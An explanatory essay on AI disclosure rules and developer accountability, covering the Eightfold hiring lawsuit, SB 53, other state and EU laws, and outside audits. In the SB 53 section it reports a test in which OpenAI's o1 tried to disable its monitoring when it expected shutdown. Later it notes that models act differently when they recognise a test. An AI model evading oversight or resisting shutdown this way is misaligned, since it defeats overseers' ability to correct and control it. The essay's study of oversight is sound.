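# Disclosure and Transparency as Means of Holding AI Developers to Account

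## What disclosure is and how it is meant to produce accountability

Disclosure rules for artificial intelligence are laws and voluntary schemes under which companies reveal how they build, test and govern their AI systems. Some cover the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, while others cover narrower software, such as the programs that lenders use to assess borrowers or that employers use to rank applicants. Companies know how their systems work and outsiders mostly do not, so the rules are meant to give outsiders the information they need to hold companies to account.

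The idea is much older than AI. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, trace it to the Enlightenment view that citizens can and should scrutinise those who rule them, and to a Swedish law of 1766 on public access to state information. People disagree about whether outsiders can do much with what they learn about an AI system.

### A job application at PayPal

In December 2025 Erin Kistler, a product manager with about 19 years' experience, applied through PayPal's website for two senior jobs and got neither an interview nor an offer. The application form's web address included the name of Eightfold AI, which sells employers software for ranking applicants. The next month she and a second applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that the software scores applicants from 0 to 5 by "likelihood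 of success", that it draws on data well beyond the application, and that employers often discard low scorers before anyone looks at them. Kistler says that nobody gave her clear notice of this, showed her a copy of the report on her or let her dispute it.

Eightfold denies these allegations. The National Law Review quotes the company as saying that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers." In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argues that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 federal law on credit reports and background checks that the plaintiffs rely on, does not cover software that employers use internally, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

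A good deal about Eightfold's software was already public when Kistler applied. Her lawyers based their description of it on the company's data sheets, privacy policy and patent, and on a post by one of its engineers. By their account of that post, the software first uses a language model to compare the applicant's history with the job description. It then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, how well the applicant's seniority fits the job, and the applicant's resemblance to high-performing employees who have held it. Finally it combines these into a prediction, using what it has learned from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and positions with known outcomes. These sources don't show what score Kistler received, or whether anyone at PayPal looked at it.

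Kistler needs to know that she was given a score, what it was, which data went into it, and whom to ask for a correction. A regulator could do little with one score and would want to know how often the software is wrong across many thousands of applicants, whether the errors fall more heavily on one group, and what Eightfold did when it found out. A court needs evidence that connects the score to the rejection, such as what the recruiter saw and who made the decision. It also needs facts that fit the statute. In this case, the source of the data may be decisive, since part of Eightfold's defence is that the data came from candidates and employers.

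### Transparency, disclosure, access and explanation

Transparency, disclosure and access are different things, though writers on AI often use the words interchangeably. Transparency is the condition in which outsiders can learn, by any means, how an AI system and its developer work. Disclosure is one of those means, in which the developer or user of a system gives information to the public or to a chosen body. Access is permission for an outsider to examine the system, its data or its records directly, or to question its staff. If Eightfold published its error rates, that would be disclosure. If it let a regulator's statisticians run the software on applications they chose themselves, that would be access, and the statisticians could look for things that Eightfold had not considered or did not want to reveal.

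Outsiders can sometimes learn a fair amount without the company's help. Aula and Erkkilä describe audits in which researchers compare a system's outcomes to look for signs of bias, without seeing inside it. This is harder with a hiring tool whose scores only employers see.

An explanation is an account of why a system behaves as it does, or why it produced a particular result. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes techniques for explaining a whole model from techniques for explaining a single prediction. Kistler wants an explanation of a single prediction. The paper also draws on the work of Tim Miller, a computer scientist who studied how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, such as why a different applicant ranked above them, and the person answering selects one or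 two causes from many. This selection makes an explanation easier to follow, but it also gives the company some control over what the listener believes. Explanations can mislead experts too. The paper cites an experiment in which data scientists trusted visual explanations too much and failed to notice that the models were not working properly. Some laws give people a right to an explanation of a decision, which is narrower than a right to see the records behind it.

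Labels that mark a picture or text as AI-made are meant to help people recognise synthetic content, but they don't give anyone a way to judge how the developer behaved.

### What a company can disclose, and to whom

| Kind of information | What it would be for a hiring tool | Who could use it most readily |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The past hiring records from which the software learned | Researchers and auditors looking for old bias |
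| Model | The method that turns an application into a score, or the software itself | Auditors and expert witnesses |
| Test results | Error rates, overall and for each group of applicants | Regulators, and employers choosing a product |
| Company procedures | Who approves a new version and who handles complaints | Regulators and courts |
| Incidents | Known failures, such as a profile that mixed up two people | Regulators and other developers |
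| Real-world use | Which employers turn the ranking on, and what recruiters do with it | Regulators, courts and rejected applicants |

No element in the table is enough by itself. Aula and Erkkilä argue that each gives only a partial view, because problems can come from the way a perfectly open algorithm interacts with particular data in a particular setting. They add that publishing the training data may help the developer's engineers fix mistakes without giving a citizen any basis for redress.

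Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, put much of this information into a few standard documents. A system card is a report published with a model that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Many of the tests are capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do under stated conditions. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to produce versions of all three. System cards and safety frameworks are public documents about a model or a company in general, so neither would contain anything about a person in Kistler's position.

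Who receives information matters as much as what is disclosed. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, distinguish the people about whom a system makes decisions, the public at large, and commercial competitors. These groups overlap, but they would use the same facts differently. An applicant could use the details of a scoring method to correct an error or to pad a résumé, and a rival could use them to copy the product. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that a rule can give different audiences different information, so disclosure is not an all-or-nothing choice.

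They propose doing this in stages. A company would first disclose its error rates and how outcomes differ between groups, which neither exposes trade secrets nor helps applicants game the system. If the outcomes looked lopsided, the company would have to explain them, and the law would presume in favour of further disclosure unless the company could show good reason against it. Kistler would not have to understand the software; somebody with more time and training would see the pattern and ask about it. This is awkward to apply to hiring, because an employer finds out how the people it hired turned out but seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done, so its rate of wrongful rejections is largely guesswork.

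Publishing to everyone has an advantage over a carefully targeted rule because nobody has to guess beforehand who will spot the problem. In practice, few members of the public read such documents. They depend on intermediaries, such as journalists, researchers, auditors and campaign groups, to turn the information into something others can use.

### Bovens's account of accountability

Politicians and companies use "accountability" as a word of praise, often without saying who must answer to whom. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed defining it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and defend its conduct, the forum can question the actor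 and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, and it need not be the actor's superior. Usually the actor first tells the forum what it did, the forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and finally the forum passes judgment. Consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined public image. Someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman who exposes bad administration often has to rely on parliament to pressure the minister. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if nobody ever imposes any, because without it the actor is merely providing information.

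Transparency does not meet this definition. Bovens calls it a very important prerequisite because it can give a forum the facts, but it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. When a developer voluntarily publishes a system card, for example, the card is addressed to no one in particular, and no reader has the standing to demand an answer to a follow-up question. Even an excellent card does not by itself make the developer answer to anyone, though a regulator or a court may later find it useful for that purpose.

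Bovens wrote about European public institutions, and his scheme needs some adjustment for private companies. Officials already owe duties to parliaments and courts because of their office. A software company deals with its customers, and Eightfold's customers are employers. In her suit, Kistler is in effect trying to show that Eightfold owed her a duty as well, under a law from 1970.

A further difficulty is that accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what an actor has done, while a safety framework is a plan for what a developer will do. The framework becomes useful for accountability when somebody later compares it with the developer's conduct, which requires information about that conduct too. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people admire an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement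 under which a forum can call the organisation to account. Disclosure laws aim at the mechanism, which a company that means well can still lack.

### Four steps from disclosure to consequence

For disclosure to produce accountability in this sense, the rule must require the right information, the developer must supply it truthfully, a forum must understand it, and consequences must follow. If each step had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). The steps are not really independent, since a developer that expects hard questions and a fine has more reason to be truthful. But the arithmetic helps explain why a well-drafted rule can still achieve little, and Kistler's case shows how each step could fail.

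**The right information.** A law requiring Eightfold to publish a general description of its scoring method would not help Kistler, because the company has already published one. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is much closer to what she needs. Where it applies, an employer must give the applicant a separate notice and get her permission before obtaining a report on her, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. Her complaint quotes the Senate's original reasoning for the Act: a person who does not know that he lost a job because of a report "has no opportunity to be confronted with the charges against him".

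Applicants can get as far as court and still lack the facts they need. In *Mobley v. Workday*, another suit over hiring software, more than 15,000 people have joined a claim of age discrimination. To belong to the group, each must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. According to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, Workday argued in November 2026 that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Workday also said that the data the plaintiffs had obtained through the court did not include anyone's age. The judge is due to hear Workday's arguments in March 2027. If Workday is right, the plaintiffs still do not know who received a score or how old those people were, even after a judge helped them get information.

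If Eightfold had to send Kistler her score and a list of the data behind it, she could not tell whether the list was complete. The two sides already disagree about what data the software uses. The plaintiffs allege that it gathers social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity. They also point to Eightfold's privacy policy, which they read as confirming that it takes professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. Eightfold says its data comes from candidates and customers. Another statement from Eightfold would not settle the disagreement, so somebody would have to examine its records.

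**Disclosure needs a forum that understands it.** Eightfold's own material, which the plaintiffs quote, describes the score as a match between a candidate and a job as the employer has calibrated it. Even if the list is complete and accurate, a score of 2.5 means little to anyone who has not seen that calibration. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software also labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert", which would be much harder to disprove than a wrong date of employment. Kistler has a degree in computer science and a better chance than most of making sense of such a file. Aula and Erkkilä warn that transparency measures often lack a critical audience, because most citizens have neither the knowledge nor the resources to challenge an algorithmic decision, and that large volumes of data can hide what matters.

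**Consequences.** Suppose Kistler receives an accurate copy of her file, understands it and finds a mistake. If the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies, Eightfold must investigate, correct the error and notify the employer. A wilful breach can cost it between $100 and $1,000 each time, plus punitive damages. If the court accepts Eightfold's argument that the Act does not cover its software, the Act would not require the company to reply to any correction she sent.

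She might turn to discrimination law instead. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that the judge in the Workday case allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to go forward in June 2026. But such a claim concerns how a tool treats whole groups of applicants, and Kistler's own file, however accurate, would not show this because it would contain only one score.

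## The case for putting disclosure first

Kistler's lawyers need facts about one decision, but legislators who want to regulate frontier developers have a more basic problem. They don't know what the newest models can do, what the companies are doing about the dangers, or which rules would help. One response is to make developers disclose what they know, and to write stricter rules once that evidence is available.

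*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of this view. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on AI safety, in September 2024 and asked three scholars for advice. The resulting report endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", and the state enacted SB 53 about three months later. *Trust but Verify*, which Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues published with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, defends that law and advises the state on carrying it out. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees that disclosure should come first. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules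 can follow.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and co-wrote the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic, and one of the Carnegie report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. Another co-author has joined the California office that receives developers' reports. They did the work before they moved, and the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but the people who designed this policy, defended it, and now work under it or administer it are a small group.

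### Evidence before rules

The argument starts from the fact that developers know things about their models that others don't. A developer chooses which tests to run on a new model, sees the results first, and may use the model inside the company before anyone else can try it. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on how much they made public. The developers averaged 34% for training data, 31% for measures against risk, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use.

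Much of the California Report's information about growing dangers comes from the developers' own system cards. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The next month Anthropic wrote that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Legislators in Sacramento could read this because the two companies chose to publish it. A company could have chosen to withhold such findings, which is the main reason for making disclosure compulsory.

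Supporters also point to how quickly detailed rules go out of date. In June 2025 the California Report recorded that most experts thought models could not carry out programming projects lasting several days on their own. Ten months later Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A law from mid-2025 that specified which dangers to test for, and how, might well have required the wrong tests. A duty to publish whatever risk assessments the developer currently makes can remain useful when capabilities change unexpectedly, provided the developer assesses the right risks.

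Timing is another reason to start with disclosure. If governments act early, on thin evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared for the harm and it may be too late to prevent it. Bommasani and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A disclosure rule is attractive here because it gives officials some information about the danger if it appears, and does fairly little harm if it doesn't, since developers will only have written some unnecessary reports.

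Finally, disclosure is supposed to help legislators write better laws. Suppose every large developer's reports describe tests of whether its models can help someone make biological weapons, but hardly any describe tests of what a model does when engineers leave it running overnight inside the company. A legislator could see the gap and write a rule for it. Bommasani and colleagues expect competition to help in the meantime, since a developer with weak safeguards would look bad beside its rivals. They think the burden would be small because companies already produce much of this information for their own use.

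They don't think disclosure is enough. They describe transparency as "an instrumental, rather than terminal, goal", and they also propose outside testing, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm. Developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand their own models.

The case for putting disclosure first is weakest in its assumption that there will be time for a second step. The California Report itself records that some experts thought the gravest risks were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. A few years of gathering evidence would be worthwhile if the longer estimate is right, but if the shorter one is, a government that had only asked for reports would be in much the same position as one that had waited.

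### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Bommasani and colleagues support their argument with historical cases, the most detailed of which is tobacco. By the 1950s outside studies were linking smoking to lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. But the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. From 1966 federal rules required them to print on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". They had lobbied for a single line, and they fought stronger warnings such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Lawsuits eventually made their internal evidence public. The 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

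The oil industry's record is similar. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to the California Report, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

The early internet offers a different lesson, that problems are easier to fix before a design is established. A 1976 article described 339 computer crimes and warned that most operating systems were very difficult to secure. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself onto 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses were still there when the network passed from the military to business, and by then they were much harder to remove.

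The argument for disclosure is in one respect stronger for AI than for tobacco or oil. Doctors could count deaths among smokers without any help from the tobacco companies, and university scientists made climate projections that agreed with Exxon's. But outsiders cannot study a model that exists only inside the company that trained it. Secrecy in the older industries mostly prolonged disputes over findings that others had reached independently, while in AI it can prevent anyone outside the company from making such findings.

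The comparison of motives is less convincing, and Bommasani and colleagues write that they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies. Several AI developers publish alarming results about their own products, which no cigarette maker did in 1954. They might stop if a result threatened a profitable release, and the older cases give some reason to worry that they would.

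The internet case does not really support disclosure. The weaknesses were public twelve years before Morris's program spread, in a journal that specialists read. Officials had the information but lacked the will, or perhaps the authority, to use it. The case is a good argument for acting early, but it is weak evidence that missing information holds governments back.

Tobacco regulation also shows that a modest first law can block a stronger second one, which is a problem for people who want disclosure to come first. The warning on the packet was a mild, early information rule, and the California Report describes how weaker federal regulation overrode states that wanted to do more. This could happen again, since the Trump administration has asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state laws on AI, according to CSIS. Supporters could reply that the packet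 carried one vague sentence while companies kept their research private, whereas a law like SB 53 requires companies to disclose the results of their own assessments. That distinction is fair, but a better first law could still block stronger ones later.

Bommasani and colleagues show that an industry can prosper under regulation with three examples: pesticides, building codes and seat belts. But in all three, governments told companies what to do. California limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and federal law has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. None of the examples shows an early disclosure law producing the evidence for a better one, as the argument for putting disclosure first requires.

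### What SB 53 requires

California's law is the main test of the approach. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the enacted text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, distinguishes two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later training that modifies the model. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and a model above the threshold would therefore have to report incidents and publish some basic facts at release, but would not need a safety framework.

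Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Discrimination by hiring software falls well outside this definition, even if it affects many thousands of applicants.

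| What the developer provides | Which developers | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large | The public | At all times; reviewed yearly, with material changes and the reasons for them published within 30 days |
| Basic release report, covering intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company | All | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
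| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Large | The public | With the release report |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | Large | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Incident report | All | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
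| Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The Act sets no minimum for any of these. A developer chooses its own danger thresholds, and although it must address the use of outside assessors, CSIS reads the final text as leaving it free not to hire any. This approach follows from the argument that rules go out of date, because the legislature fixed the topics and left the content to the people who know the technology.

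The duty to report on internal use is the most unusual. A company may use its best model internally for months before selling it, and give it access to the company's code and computers. The California Report mentions a test in which OpenAI's o1, led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down, tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. A law that applied only from release would not cover such behaviour before then, when only the developer could see it.

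But the public doesn't see these summaries. The Act exempts them from California's public records law, along with incident reports and whistleblower reports. The Office of Emergency Services must also limit internal-use reports to staff who need them. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on incidents, with details anonymised and combined. The Act doesn't require a similar public report on what the office learns about internal use.

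Developers may also redact parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The Act doesn't specify who may ask to see that version.

Two further provisions are meant to keep the documents accurate. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages it, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith doesn't break this rule even if it proves wrong. A developer also may not punish employees who work on the risk of these incidents for reporting a breach of the Act or a serious danger to the public to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company.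 If such an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This protection doesn't cover every engineer who notices a problem, although other California whistleblower law may cover some of the others.

Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Several violations would cost more, and a state lawsuit would also be embarrassing, but the maximum would be a negligible expense for the leading developers. Members of the public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which may review the reports but need not. In Bovens's terms, the attorney general is a forum that can bring consequences. The Office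 of Emergency Services reads what developers send, but the Act gives it no express power to ask them for anything further.

### How a published plan becomes binding

Leading developers were writing safety frameworks before California required them, and the legislature acknowledged this in the preamble to SB 53. The law changed the consequences of breaking a framework. Suppose a company promised in its framework not to release a model until a particular safeguard had passed a test. In 2025 the company could have skipped the test, and critics could have complained. The California Report pointed out that an employee who exposed this might have had no legal protection, because releasing a model in breach of company policy may not break any law.

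SB 53 closes that gap by requiring a large developer to write, publish, implement and "comply with" its framework. Failing to do so is a violation, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for it. Falsely claiming to have complied is a separate violation. Because a breach is now unlawful, the Act protects a risk specialist who reports it to the attorney general.

This lets the state enforce detailed technical commitments that it could not have written itself. It has to find out whether the company did what it promised, rather than decide which test is best for a model that doesn't exist yet. That is easier for a lawyer to determine, at least when the promise is clear.

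That condition gives developers a reason to be vague. A promise to "run test X and delay release if the score exceeds Y" is easy to enforce, while a promise to "conduct appropriate testing" is almost impossible to breach. A careful company with a precise framework therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one with a vague framework. The requirement to cover all ten subjects limits this, and so does embarrassment, because a company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the law holds a developer only to its current framework and doesn't require the next one to be as strong.

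### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. CSIS finds that it shares the core of California's SB 53, which requires developers to assess severe risks, take measures against them and publish a safety protocol. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and it does not protect whistleblowers. New York's legislators first included mandatory outside evaluation but removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill became law. Both states instead ask developers to disclose whether outside evaluators were involved.

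Illinois went further than California and New York, mainly by requiring a yearly audit of developers' safety practices by an independent third party. The audit requirement had broad support in the legislature, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The *Illinois Times* version of that article (Dougherty, 2026) describes the act as modelled on the California and New York laws and as part of a state-led push for a national framework.

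Politics explains the difference between the three states' laws better than anything learned from disclosure. Two states required information and a third required proof some months later, which is the sequence supporters of disclosure hope for, but the timing makes it doubtful that disclosure led to the third law. SB 53 had been in force for about six months when Pritzker signed the Illinois law, and the California Report mentions that Illinois was already considering annual audits in 2025, before any of these laws existed.

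Separate state laws also leave the evidence divided among states. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but the Act doesn't expressly mention the authorities of other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Without some such arrangement, officials may struggle to explain an incident that their counterparts in another state understand.

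### Reports to regulators in the European Union

The EU's AI Act relies more on disclosure to regulators than on disclosure to the public. According to Bommasani and colleagues, developers of general-purpose models must publish information about their training data and copyright policies, while other disclosures, such as how they reduce risk, go to the EU, national governments and companies that build products on the model. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the scope of this duty is uncertain because it depends on a single definition.

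The EU's rules and California's differ in degree. California also keeps its most sensitive reports confidential. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and CSIS counts the code among the schemes under which developers publish at least a shortened safety framework. But the EU's rules cover more models and more risks. Their computing threshold is lower, and the Commission can also designate smaller models that it considers dangerous. The risks covered include large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights as well as mass casualties.

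Under the timetable in the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, which its directors would have to take seriously.

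A regulator can receive details that a company would black out of a public document, and under the AI Act the Commission can demand more. But if only the regulator sees this information, oversight depends on one reader. If the AI Office is short of staff, or reluctant to offend a large company, outsiders may never find out what it overlooked. Bommasani and colleagues prefer public disclosure in many cases because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and governments have limited resources. They accept that some information should go only to an agency or a certified auditor.

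### From the first law to the next

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be the last. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. So their defence of the law depends on how soon further steps follow.

The official route is slow. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the first yearly report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027. California bills ordinarily take effect the following January (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so a law passed in 2027 in response to that report would normally take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. The Carnegie report describes models that went from posing hypothetical risks to breaking into external databases in about half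 that time. There are quicker routes, such as an urgent bill with a two-thirds majority or an executive order, and the state can pass individual incident reports to legislators without waiting for the yearly one.

California hasn't waited. Moses describes a new law that creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029, though neither requires developers to be audited. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies by 16 November on compulsory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the state had published proposals by 20 November that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories.

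The federal government also acted after learning about Mythos. CSIS reports that the White House, which had opposed state rules on frontier AI, briefly considered requiring the most capable models to go through a government process before release. The order the White House issued in June 2026 made that process voluntary.

These events support the broad claim that officials change their minds when they learn what developers know, but they give less support to SB 53 in particular. Hashim and colleagues trace the alarm of November 2026 to a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own development, and to similar evidence from OpenAI. SB 53 does not expressly require developers to publish how much their models speed up their own research.

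## The case that outsiders must be able to check

California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but someone has to discover the breach first. If a company promises to run a particular test before every release and later publishes a satisfactory result, officials cannot tell from the result whether engineers ran the test properly, carelessly or not at all. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves the state dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases.

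Supporters of disclosure mostly agree that someone should check what developers disclose. The California Report called independent verification necessary, citing the tobacco companies as the reason. Supporters disagree about whether checking can wait for a later law. ARI thinks that a federal law, at least, can't leave it for later, because a developer's description of its own conduct is only a claim until someone independent can test it.

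Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows what outside review can add. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read both versions and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public statement wasn't exactly false, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

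In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about an earlier Anthropic report, concluding that it did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. Anthropic invited the reviewer in both times, but a company with more to hide might not have.

### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, is the best-known early argument for deeper access. Outside testers at the time mostly had black-box access, which let them type prompts into a model and read the replies. Casper and colleagues argued that testers can find failures this way but cannot rule out others, and often cannot tell what caused the ones they find. They wanted auditors to have white-box access to the model's internal numbers and computations, and "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code,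 documents and internal test results.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That a model can do something dangerous, or treats two similar people differently | Failures that nobody thought to try, and how the model behaves when it isn't being tested |
| Model internals | Whether a safeguard removed an ability or merely hid it, and some of the causes of an answer | How the model came to be like this, and what the company does with it |
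| Training data and saved versions from during training | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, or included the answers to a test | What managers knew about the problem |
| Company records | Whether the company ran the tests it promised, and when it learned the results | Anything that staff didn't write down or the company didn't hand over |
| Interviews with staff | How people made decisions in practice, and which other records to ask for | Whether their recollections are accurate |

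An auditor who can only query a hiring tool could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's age and compare the scores. A consistent gap would be strong evidence of a problem, but the auditor would need the vendor's records to learn whether the vendor already knew about it.

Some frontier models behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes them harder to test with queries. An examiner who can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, may notice when this happens, but that reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced the answer.

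Since 2024 the debate has moved from how deeply outsiders can examine a model to when they can start. Until recently, outsiders often tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst failures may happen while the company uses an unreleased model internally. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Outsiders with full white-box access to a finished model would therefore miss a good deal, although the outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues proposed would let them examine some of it.

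Companies have also become more willing to give outside examiners access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the company voluntarily gave it internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a later assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in which all four companies also took part voluntarily.

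### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor works inside a company for weeks or months, using its systems and talking to its staff, but is employed by someone else. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who are stationed inside some banks. Sam Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

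Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

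| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people; Anthropic has pledged ongoing access | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Scope | Access similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Whether models try to undermine human control, using selected models and records | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, using a handful of models |
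| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

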